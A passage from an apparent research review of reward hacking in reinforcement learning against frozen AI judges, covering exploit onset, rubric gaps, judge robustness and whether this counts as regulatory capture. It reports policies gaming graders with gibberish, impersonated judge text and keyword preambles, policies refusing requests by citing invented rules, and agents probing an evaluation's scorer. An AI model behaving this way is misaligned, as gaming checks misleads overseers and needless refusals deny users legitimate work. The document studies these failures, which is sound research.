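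To grow, an exploit also has to beat the group's mean, which is higher on easy problems. An exploit that the judge accepts half the time is well above the mean at *q* = 0.2 and below it at *q* = 0.64. This explains why some exploits on the easy set never grew despite exposures of up to 9.4 rewarded answers per step, when 1.92 had been enough on the hard set. Lyu and colleagues built a second score that weights propensity by the expected advantage, which accounts for the group's mean. It separated the exploits that grew from the rest 99% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure.

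The two sets also drew on different sources of problems. Lyu and colleagues did not train on sets from a single source, but they found the same gap in advantage among problems from one source. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as some versions of GRPO do, would make the advantages smaller, but they would still be about twice as large on hard problems.

Developers get the most from training on problems that the policy can't yet reliably solve, but an exploit that the judge accepts also helps the policy most on those problems.

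### Blocking one exploit

A developer who spots an exploit might add a rule that rejects it. Lyu and colleagues tried this by repeating four runs, each with one kind of exploit blocked.

- In two runs they blocked the exploit with the highest false-positive rate. This made no difference to which exploit came first, because the policy had been heading for another one.
- In a third they blocked the exploit that had originally come first. The runner-up by exposure took its place.
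- In the fourth they again blocked the original first exploit, but the exploit that replaced it ranked only third by exposure among those left. The judge accepted the top-ranked one 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% of ordinary output that it accepted, so that exploit stayed flat. The second and third had almost equal exposures, at 2.15 and 2.04 rewarded answers per step.

Exposure correctly identified the replacement or surviving exploit in three of the four runs, while false-positive rate alone did so in none. Blocking the original first exploit delayed the onset of exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

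*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports a similar shift in coding models graded by incomplete tests. When the researchers blocked some loopholes, the models turned to others that still earned a reward. Switching to a complete set of tests suppressed the cheating, but it came back quickly once the researchers restored the flawed tests.

Their results also suggest that larger models may not search entirely by chance. In its written reasoning at step 40, one model treated a trick as a legitimate solution. By step 140, it wrote that the trick did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. Before cheating became frequent, the models had become better at predicting what the tests would accept. A propensity measured before training can't reflect skills that the policy learns during training.

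Even without a rule, the first exploit may not last. Once it fills most of each group, the group's mean reward approaches the exploit's acceptance rate, so the exploit stops gaining. Another exploit that the judge accepts more often can then overtake it, if the policy still occasionally produces that second exploit. This happened in three of the six runs with two seeded exploits. The second exploit took off between 10 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. Exposure predicts the first exploit much better than the final one.

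### Exploits that accompany good answers

The exploits in these mathematics runs replaced the answer. Judges of open-ended writing may instead favour a feature that both good and bad answers can have, such as a friendly closing line. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by giving a judge known biases. Their environment, CHERRL, uses two copies of the same model as judges. One scores the answer against a marking scheme, and the other checks only for a chosen feature. The policy, a model with 4 billion weights, received the first judge's score plus 0.5 if the feature was present.

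They tested four features on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. The features were certain words, a warm tone, praise for the answer itself, and a particular structure. They dated the start of each exploit to the point where the biased reward had diverged from the clean one and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They later used these dates to test a detector that reads training logs.

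| Task | Favoured feature | Onset step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Structure | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Tone | None | |
| Health | Structure | None | |

The odds ratio is the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one, measured over the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers, and a ratio below 1 means it is more common in unsuccessful ones.

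Features with low ratios took longest to spread, which the growth equation may explain. An answer's total reward is its honest score plus the bonus, so a feature that tends to appear in good answers spreads partly because of their higher honest scores. Answers containing self-praise tended to be worse, and their lower honest scores cancelled part of the bonus. Egashira and colleagues found a similar pattern when they made an arithmetic checker accept any answer that contained a particular three-word phrase. Less common phrases still spread if they usually accompanied correct working, but became rarer if they usually accompanied mistakes.

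Wang and colleagues have only six onsets, and their order doesn't match the ratios perfectly, since the feature with the highest ratio came third. Most of the ratios are below 1, so the pattern is mainly that features associated with bad answers spread late. The ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature was to begin with. Wang and colleagues suggest that two biases never spread because they were rare, but they did not run those cases longer to check.

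A larger bonus made the onset earlier but didn't change this pattern. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70 for words on the health task, but only from step 316 to step 262 for structure on the instruction task. Once the policy had found the structure, the size of the bonus hardly affected how fast it spread. The share of answers with the structure took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% at every bonus size. The structure was probably hard for the policy to produce, since the policy managed it only 66% of the time when asked outright, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

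### How far the prediction reaches

Lyu and colleagues trained only one policy, a small one, in short runs on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They looked for 14 known kinds of exploit, and a larger policy might find others. They also had to plant examples of the exploits, which made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs. None of the three unseeded controls showed any exploitation. Even a judge that accepted every exploit would have given the unseeded policy an exposure below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any exploit that came first. The experiment therefore shows which of several reachable exploits a policy will find first, but not how often real policies can reach one.

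Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a policy trained against an accept-or-reject judge collapsed within about 170 steps in five of ten runs, mostly into empty answers.

Exposure is also less useful for comparing runs with different settings. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 coding runs with deliberate loopholes and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers cheated. Some policies that cheated more at the start took longer to reach onset than policies that cheated less. Onset came sooner when training moved from easy problems to hard ones and when more answers were sampled per problem. The learning rate also changed the timing, and so did chance, since repeated runs with identical settings gave different results.

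This doesn't contradict the mathematics results, which compare exploits competing within one run, where all of those settings are the same. But it does mean that a step count from one set-up may not apply to another. Deng and colleagues had more success with a simulator trained on ten runs of a small model. It predicted the typical onset for a larger model with an average error of 11%, compared with 24% for estimates from five real runs of the larger model.

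### When the search fails

An exploit the policy never produces can't spread. In both growth equations, a share of zero stays at zero, however generous the judge is. Egashira and colleagues saw this when they repeated their programming-keyword experiment with a model already trained to follow instructions. That model never produced the keyword, and it learned arithmetic about as well as it did with a perfect checker. But developers can't easily confirm that a policy never produces an exploit. Finding none in 4,000 samples shows only that the rate is probably below 0.075%.

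The search also fails if the judge hardly ever accepts the exploit. One of the seven judges in the mathematics experiment, a small model built to check answers, accepted each kind of exploit on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Lyu and colleagues tested another judge, with 27 billion weights, but decided not to train against it. It accepted its most successful exploit on only 1.5% of problems, too few for exploitation to begin within 300 steps.

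An exploit that works fairly often may still not spread if ordinary answers earn more reward. When Egashira and colleagues made their checker accept the programming keyword every time, training collapsed. When it accepted the keyword 80% of the time, the damage was smaller, and one model began to collapse but then partly recovered. At 50%, neither model took up the exploit. Ordinary answers probably came to earn more, since the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to 90% with a perfect checker, and an exploit accepted half the time would soon earn less than average. A policy that can learn the real task quickly may therefore favor ordinary answers over a moderately reliable exploit, while the same exploit could take over on problems where the policy makes little progress.

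Some faults are hard for a model to learn to trigger. Egashira and colleagues also had the checker accept any answer whose length fell within a certain range. The models mostly failed to learn to produce answers in that range, and the false-positive rate usually stayed below 30%. It rose to around 50% in some runs, mainly when the range was wide.

Finally, the run may end before the exploit becomes common. If developers continue training the same policy against the same frozen judge, the exploit resumes spreading from whatever share of the policy's outputs it had reached.

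## What has happened to fixed judges under training

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers planted exploits in the policy or faults in the grader. Others trained policies against ordinary judges without planting anything, and compared the judges' scores with a better measure of quality as training went on.

### Twelve pairs of judge and policy

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained two small policies, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights, on grade-school word problems. The eight frozen judges had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights. Wang ran 12 pairs of judge and policy, two to four times each, for at least 150 steps per run and with 64 answers per step. The judge received the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. The reward was based on the judge's confidence that the solution was right.

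Such a judge accepts some wrong answers even before training starts. To measure only what training added, Wang defined the fooled fraction:

fooled fraction = (*f* − *f*₀) / (1 − *f*₀)

where *f* is the share of the policy's wrong answers that the judge accepts now, and *f*₀ is the share it accepted at the start. A judge that goes from accepting 20% of wrong answers to accepting 60% has a fooled fraction of 0.5. Wang set each judge's pass mark so that 80% of correct answers passed at the start, and then left it alone. Since neither the judge nor the pass mark changes, any rise comes from a change in the wrong answers that the policy writes.

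The table orders the pairs by the judge's skill at the start. Skill is the AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer from the policy in its pair above a random wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. Onset is the typical step at which the fooled fraction reached 0.3, and depth is the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150. Accuracy is for 200 problems that the policy never trained on.

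| Judge | Policy | AUC | Onset | Depth | Accuracy, step 0 → 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 49 | 0.37 | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 45 | 0.41 | 61% → 61% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 17 | 0.82 | 33% → 25% |
| Llama, 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 23 | 0.67 | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo, 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 17 | 0.85 | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 23 | 0.65 | 61% → 59% |
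| Llama, 3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 19 | 0.83 | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo, 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 13 | 0.99 | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 14 | 0.98 | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 18 | 0.98 | 61% → 47% |
| Llama, 3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 34 | 0.80 | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 17 | 0.97 | 61% → 43% |

No pair's average accuracy rose more than four percentage points above its starting level at any test, but the judge's acceptance rate for the same held-out answers rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it. With the 3B Qwen judge and the smaller policy, the acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

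The answers that fooled the judges were mostly fluent, confident solutions that contained a mistake. In a sample of 220, the first mistake was a wrong plan in 127 cases, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. These answers were not longer than the wrong answers the judges rejected, so a filter for padding would not have caught them.

Accuracy may have stayed flat because the policies had little to gain from 150 steps, so Wang trained both again with the same settings but with true answers as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges had prevented a real improvement. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so its lack of progress can't be attributed to the judges. With true answers it still solved 32% of the problems at step 150, so the steep falls in accuracy can be attributed to the judges.

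Accuracy looked better on the training samples, where it rose at first in 11 of the 12 pairs, in one case from 23% to 47%. But a policy samples its training answers with some randomness, while Wang's held-out test always took the most probable next word. When he examined four of these pairs at step 50, the policies were mostly giving their usual answers more consistently, and those answers were right about as often as before.

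### Depth and pace

Policies tended to fool more skilled judges less deeply. Across the 12 pairs, the rank correlation between the judge's AUC and depth was −0.69, with an interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The interval should be wider, because the pairs share judges and policies. Within each family of models, the larger judge was fooled less deeply. Across families, size alone predicted depth poorly, since the three judges with 7 to 8 billion weights had depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 against the same policy.

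It is less clear what determines how quickly a fixed judge is fooled. The speed might depend on the gap in ability between judge and policy, or on the judge alone. Wang chose two comparisons in advance to distinguish these theories. In one, the 3B judge had a larger advantage over the smaller policy than the 7B judge had over the larger policy. Under the gap theory, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long, but its fooled fraction reached 0.3 in less than half the time. The second comparison also counted against the gap theory.

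Those two comparisons are evidence against the gap theory, but the full set of pairs is inconclusive. Onset had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the judge's AUC and 0.15 with the gap, and both intervals include zero. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it could solve the problems about as well as the policy. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a judge that is clearly weaker than the model it grades.

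### Room for error

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar gap between score and accuracy in a 4-billion-parameter model that graded itself. The model answered grade-school problems, judged its answers without an answer key, and then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. A frozen copy of the starting model also accepted more wrong answers, passing 65% of those the model gave before training and 89% of those it gave afterwards. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed.

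Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose, by making the model answer without written reasoning. A short calculation shows why this matters. If *A* is the policy's accuracy, *f* is the judge's false-positive rate and *m* is the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − *A*)*f* − *Am*

which can never exceed 1 − *A*. At 20% accuracy there is room for a gap of 80 points, and training produced 74. When the model could reason first, it started at 76% to 88% accuracy and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. On a set of factual questions that it already answered truthfully 89% of the time, the judge passed slightly fewer answers than were true.

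However, a judge can be unsound even when the gap is small. In one of the runs with written reasoning, the gap was under nine points, but the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers that remained.

### Criteria credited by mistake

Medical advice and scientific explanations have no answer key, so developers often grade them with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. The judge decides which criteria the answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy this way in medicine and in science.

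The experiments compared two judges. Before training, the weak one, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited about 10% of criteria in medicine and 20% in science, as measured against the majority vote of three stronger models from different companies. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, wrongly credited about 5% in both fields but cost much more to run. The same three models served as the reference panel during training and never contributed to the reward.

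A policy's score can rise because its answers are better or because the judge is making more mistakes. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy on 300 prompts per field every 25 steps and looked only at newly credited criteria, meaning those the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous test. Then

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

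If the judge newly credits 100 criteria of equal weight and all three panel members reject 40 of them, the rate is 40%. Requiring unanimous rejection keeps the estimate low.

| Field | Rate under the weak judge | Rate under the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of the new gains the weak judge counted were false. The rate of false gains can rise because the policy makes more of them or because it makes fewer real ones. Both probably contributed, since the panel's scores levelled off while the weak judge's kept rising. Results on a separate medical benchmark also differed by judge. With the weak judge, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with the strong judge it was still improving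 at the end.

Repeating the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion weights gave nearly the same curve, which started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each setting, so some of the detail could be due to chance.

They also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake the judge made. In 36% the answer met only part of the criterion, in 35% the judge credited something the answer had implied or left out, and in 29% the answer said something related but different. These proportions hardly changed during training and were much the same for both judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many mistakes.

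### What a rubric leaves out

Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly can reward bad answers if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by asking the panel to compare the policy before and after it was trained with the strong medical judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them.

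Scored on a seven-point scale without the rubric, the trained policy's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

The likely reason is that rubrics tend to reward including things more than avoiding errors. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a warning or a format, and less than 9% to errors or other things it should avoid. Listing what a good answer mentions is much easier than listing every way an answer can mislead. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false. This evidence is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with rebalanced rubrics to confirm the cause.

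A stronger judge reduced this problem but did not remove it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Calling three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric into the policy's own prompt and sampled ten answers. They then calculated how probable the policy found those answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

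self-internalization gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The averages are per token (a word or part of a word). The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in its prompt. The gap closes as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them.

Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training. In all four runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The weak judge's own score was highest at or near the last checkpoint, so it gave no sign that the panel's score had peaked.

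The gap's correlation with the panel's score was at least 0.91 in every run, but two quantities that both climb through a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the matching peaks are better evidence. The signal also can't detect what the rubric omits, because it only measures how closely the policy follows the rubric. Under the strong judge, the signal kept improving to the end, even though the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the untrained policy.

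### Accuracy on a fixed test set

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) showed in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that the natural way to choose a judge, picking the one most accurate on a fixed set of graded answers, can fail. They trained a policy with 7 billion weights on mathematics problems with known answers. A rule-based checker graded each answer first, and a judge with 1.5 billion weights regraded the ones it rejected.

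Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the judge for grading. On a test set of difficult cases, the share of correct answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct rose from 68% to 73%. To assess how both versions performed in training, they had GPT-4o regrade 1,000 of the policy's answers at each checkpoint and used its grades as the reference.

With the original judge, the reward stayed close to the reference score, and the best checkpoint averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the rules alone. With the fine-tuned judge, the reward rose sharply at about iteration 450, but the reference score did not. It then fell steeply, and training collapsed. The policy had begun answering with single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. The best checkpoint from that run averaged 55.6%.

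Lyu and colleagues later measured the same two judges and found a probable cause. Fine-tuning had raised the share of problems on which the judge accepted one particular symbol from 13% to 63%, although the judge had become more accurate on ordinary answers. Testing only on ordinary answers can't reveal this increase.

The original judge was also vulnerable, accepting bare symbols 24% of the time when Huang and colleagues submitted them directly. They suspect that their policies were too weak to exploit it. A low propensity to exploit it would also explain why the policies did not, since one of the seeded policies in Lyu and colleagues' experiments did exploit that judge.

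Judges of open-ended writing show a similar mismatch. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges fine-tuned to reason before scoring with judges fine-tuned to score immediately. On a fixed test set, both kinds agreed with a larger reference judge to a fairly similar degree. But policies trained against the judges that scored immediately earned more and more reward even as their scores from the reference judge fell. Policies trained against the reasoning judges scored highly with both their own judges and the reference judge.

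This seems to conflict with Wang's finding that a judge's initial skill predicts how deeply a policy will fool it. The exploits may explain the difference. Wang's policies fooled their judges with fluent wrong solutions, the same sort of answer he had used to measure the AUC, while Huang and colleagues' policy used answers unlike anything in the test set. Wang also used only general-purpose judges with no extra training in grading, and he limits his conclusion to those. A fixed test may therefore be informative about mistakes the policy already makes, but not about a new kind of answer it discovers later.

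Answers also become harder to grade during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without an answer key, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. They add that nobody has directly measured how much fixed tests understate exploitable errors during training.

### When the memory is text

A system can learn a judge's weaknesses without changing its own weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes software that improves contract-reviewing AI agents by rewriting their prompts. One language model, the optimizer, proposes a change to an agent's prompt. The software then reruns the agent on test cases and keeps changes that score well.

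In one suite, a judge checked whether the agent's explanation of a problem matched a human reviewer's. The optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a stock preamble full of the judge's favoured terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at identifying faulty clauses.

Here the prompt took the place of the policy's weights. It carried the successful trick from one round to the next, while the language models started each round with no memory of earlier ones. Within a round, the optimizer continued the same conversation for up to three attempts to repair a rejected change. Wahi notes that this could also teach the optimizer to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task.

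A person could delete the preamble, but they would have to read the prompt to find it, because the change looked the same as a real improvement in the scores. In another case, a data error had marked a contract with missing tax clauses as compliant. The agent lost marks for correctly objecting, and the optimizer removed the tax rules from the prompt.

Wahi's account is a field report based on suites of 9 to 100 cases, and its pass rates come from single runs. It shows that the problem can occur, but not how often.

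### Judges that held

Several frozen judges, including the strong rubric judge, lasted to the end of training without a growing gap. Another was a 3-billion-parameter judge, tested by Huang and colleagues, that outputs a verdict directly instead of writing out its reasoning. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference throughout, and the policy kept improving. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a smaller judge of the same type was the only judge that no policy exploited.

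Judges may still benefit from reasoning, as they appeared to in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, but how a judge uses the policy's answer may matter more. When Zhou asked the self-judging model to check answers by recomputing them, it still accepted 72% of the wrong ones. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's. Training with this second procedure as the reward kept the false-positive rate at zero.

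The procedure works because a judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here. This guarantee is strong for grade-school mathematics but weak for problems the judge can't solve, and it doesn't apply to a short story, which has no single right answer.

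In other experiments, the judge had known weaknesses, but they caused no harm. Most of the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, for example, ended without any exploitation. Gupta and Joshi describe a coding experiment in which incomplete tests inflated the training reward by about eight points but did not affect performance on new problems.

A judge can also appear to hold up because the reference judge is failing in the same way. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies trained against reasoning judges earned high scores from both the training judge and the reference judge, largely by refusing requests, citing an invented rule against them, and then praising the refusal. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of models from three companies and checked it against human graders, which makes such a failure less likely but doesn't rule out errors shared by all the models. The mathematics experiments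 that compare answers with a key don't have this problem.

### Larger policies

Most of these policies had between 0.5 billion and 8 billion weights. The most capable was the comparison policy in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of ways to protect a judge by having a second player criticise the answers. This policy was roughly in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash and trained without a critic against a frozen judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in a competition for strong high-school students.

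The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it, so a weaker model was overseeing a stronger one. Unlike most of Wang's policies, this one got better at the problems before it came to rely on exploits. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for training on true answers. Accuracy then declined while the reward kept rising, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

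By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's answers contained passages written as if by the judge or another participant. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although its weights and instructions had not changed. Averaging eight verdicts on every answer did not prevent any of this. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, the decline came sooner.

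So the problem is not confined to tiny models, but it is hard to say how it changes with scale. A more capable policy makes fewer mistakes, which lowers Zhou's upper bound on the gap. It may also make more convincing mistakes, or find exploits that a small model never would. The comparisons of policy size don't settle which effect is larger. Mahmoud and colleagues found almost no difference between policies with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, and Wang's results for his two policies were mixed.

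These experiments also don't give a failure rate for judges that anyone could apply to frontier models, the most capable in existence. Gemini 2.5 Flash is well behind leading companies' current models, and Kenton and colleagues report the timing only as a percentage of the run. Most of the experiments used a single judge as the main reward, while a large developer may combine several kinds of reward, stop early or replace a failing judge. The judges that held up did so for at most a few hundred to around a thousand steps, while the first DeepSeek-R1 run lasted 10,400.

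## Whether this search is a form of capture

In the worst of these runs, the judge ended up accepting nearly all of the policy's wrong answers. If a human inspector's approvals had drifted that way, people would suspect that the firm had got to him. The argument for calling this capture has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Capture means that an overseer's verdicts come to serve the party it oversees instead of the public.
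2. Training a policy against a fixed judge can produce such verdicts.
3. Training can therefore capture a judge that nobody has bribed, befriended or threatened.

The experiments support the second premise fairly well, though it is hard to say what a policy gains from a high score. It gains nothing comparable to the money a firm makes from a lenient inspector, and the developer usually loses if the policy learns nonsense. A developer could gain by using the judge's approval to persuade customers that a poor model was good, and the verdicts would then serve the developer's interests. Otherwise, "serving the policy" can only mean giving it high scores.

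The first premise is more doubtful, because it defines capture by results alone.

### Definitions that require intent

Stigler came close to defining capture by its results when he argued, in a 1975 note, that researchers should infer a regulation's true purpose from its actual effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this approach. By their definition, capture consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". An industry can also benefit without capture, through officials' mistakes, coincidence, or a rule that serves the public and happens to suit the industry too. They cite the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

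They accept that this definition will miss some real capture, but think that false diagnoses are much more common. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have repeatedly cited the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only that one interested observer predicted it.

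Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to provide three things. The first is an account of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong. Regulation scholars often struggle to give one, but in the mathematics experiments an answer key provides it. The second is evidence of a shift away from the public interest. Several experiments measured such a shift, including Wang's, where approvals rose without a matching rise in accuracy.

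The third is evidence that the industry acted with intent and caused an appreciable part of the shift. The policy's answers caused the whole shift, since the judge stayed the same, but nobody needed to intend it. By this definition, ordinary training against a fixed judge counts as a mistake rather than capture.

### Capture without bribes

Other accounts of capture have weaker requirements. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, tries to explain why US financial regulators so often sided with the banks in the two decades before the 2008 crash. He suggests that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. In one experiment he describes, researchers labelled some players "stars" after a trivia quiz, and other players then offered the stars more money, although the labels were effectively random.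 He also reports that when a bank executive mistook a visitor from the bank's regulator for a member of the new consumer protection agency, the visitor replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Kwak calls this cultural capture because it can lead to the same decisions as bribery. He adds that it may not be capture in the strict sense, since the industry's position is sometimes a reasonable reading of the public interest. In an earlier blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he said the hard part had been distinguishing cultural capture from plain ideology.

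This definition doesn't require a bribe and doesn't always require intent, but it still involves an official whose outlook shifts towards the industry's. A regulator who has come to identify with bankers might decide an old case differently if it came back to her. A frozen judge's outlook doesn't change. Status may affect its verdicts within a single case, as when an answer wins approval because it includes a confident claim that it is correct, but the judge had that weakness before it saw any of the policy's answers.

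A closer match is the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's concept of information capture, which Kwak also discusses. US agencies must take every submission into account, so interest groups can overwhelm them with complex material. This doesn't require a bribe or any lasting change in the officials. A judge must likewise read whatever the policy writes. The essay *Who Audits the Auditors?* similarly argues that AI overseers in general can be captured by what they are shown, as human auditors can be by lunches, careers and cash. Even in information capture, though, somebody usually chooses what the overseer will see.

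### The judge that never changes

The opposing view is that training doesn't affect the judge. On this view, the policy has learned the judge's weaknesses and exploits them, much as students learn which phrases please an examiner.

One way to distinguish search from capture is to save answers from the start of training and resubmit them to the judge at the end. A captured official might well treat old submissions differently, but a frozen judge will give the same verdicts as before, apart from any randomness in how it produces them. This holds even for the judge in the debate study by Kenton and colleagues, whose assessments became shorter and more superficial only because the answers had changed.

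One argument for the word "capture" is that the public sees only the verdicts, and a judge the policy can reliably fool protects nobody. Carpenter and Moss's definition also covers regulation "in law or application", so a rule can come to serve an industry without any change in its wording. This argument is fair about the harm, but it doesn't establish the missing intent and explains little about how the harm came about.

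| Account | What the overseen party does | What changes in the overseer | Does training against a frozen judge fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results alone | Anything or nothing | Perhaps nothing | Yes |
| Carpenter and Moss | Acts with intent | Its decisions | No, because nobody need intend it |
| Cultural capture | Mixes with officials, perhaps without a plan | Its outlook | No, because the judge's outlook is fixed |
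| Information capture | Floods officials with material | Nothing lasting | Partly |
| Gaming a test | Learns what the test rewards | Nothing | Yes |

"Gaming a test" describes the mechanism best. It can still suggest a scheming test-taker, which ordinary training doesn't require.

### Who runs the search

The developer's own software does the searching, and the policy does not control it. The human equivalent would be a government that coached a firm's staff every evening to repeat whatever the inspector had liked that day. The developer's intention, however, is to improve the answers. It can also stop the run, change the reward or go back to an earlier copy of the policy, and few regulators have such powers over a firm.

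Some models appear to search on purpose. In a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

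This is much closer to the "intent and action" in the strict definition, although it resembles spying on a regulator more than winning one over. It also matters for the growth equations, which assume that a policy finds exploits by chance. A model that deliberately investigates its scorer could find an exploit within a single attempt, so the exploit's rarity in earlier samples would offer less protection. The experiments by Beigi and colleagues included coding models whose written reasoning distinguished solving a problem from passing its tests. These models may fall between chance discovery and deliberate investigation.

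### Repeat players in court

In some human institutions, one side learns much more than the other. Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) divides court users into repeat players and one-shotters. Insurance companies and prosecutors go through many similar cases, while a divorcing spouse or a car accident victim may go through only one. Repeat players know from experience what works, and they have specialists ready. They can accept losing one case for the sake of gains over many. They can also settle cases that might set a bad precedent and fight those that might set a good one.

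Only one advantage on Galanter's list depends on court staff knowing a party personally. He quotes a study of small-claims courts in which a clerk scheduled one or two large creditors each day and got to know their representatives. Because he knew them, he became more receptive to the creditor's story than to the debtor's. Most of the other advantages would remain even if the clerk remembered no one from previous days.

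Familiarity is hard to separate from skill in real courts. Galanter reports that the US government took about a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents took nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70% of the appeals it brought. Careful selection and expertise probably helped, as did the trust its lawyers had built up with the justices. A stateless judge can't build up trust in a policy from one case to the next, so any advantage the policy gains during training must come from what it has learned.

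Galanter saw a resemblance to capture. He mentions parking rules near a pier that came to suit the shipping company and the dock workers, who were always there, more than the visitors. But the imbalance he describes is between two litigants, and a training run usually has no opposing party to argue that an answer is wrong. *A Classic at 25* (1999), a later commentary on his theory, objected that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing matters in litigation.

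### A laboratory test that carmakers learned

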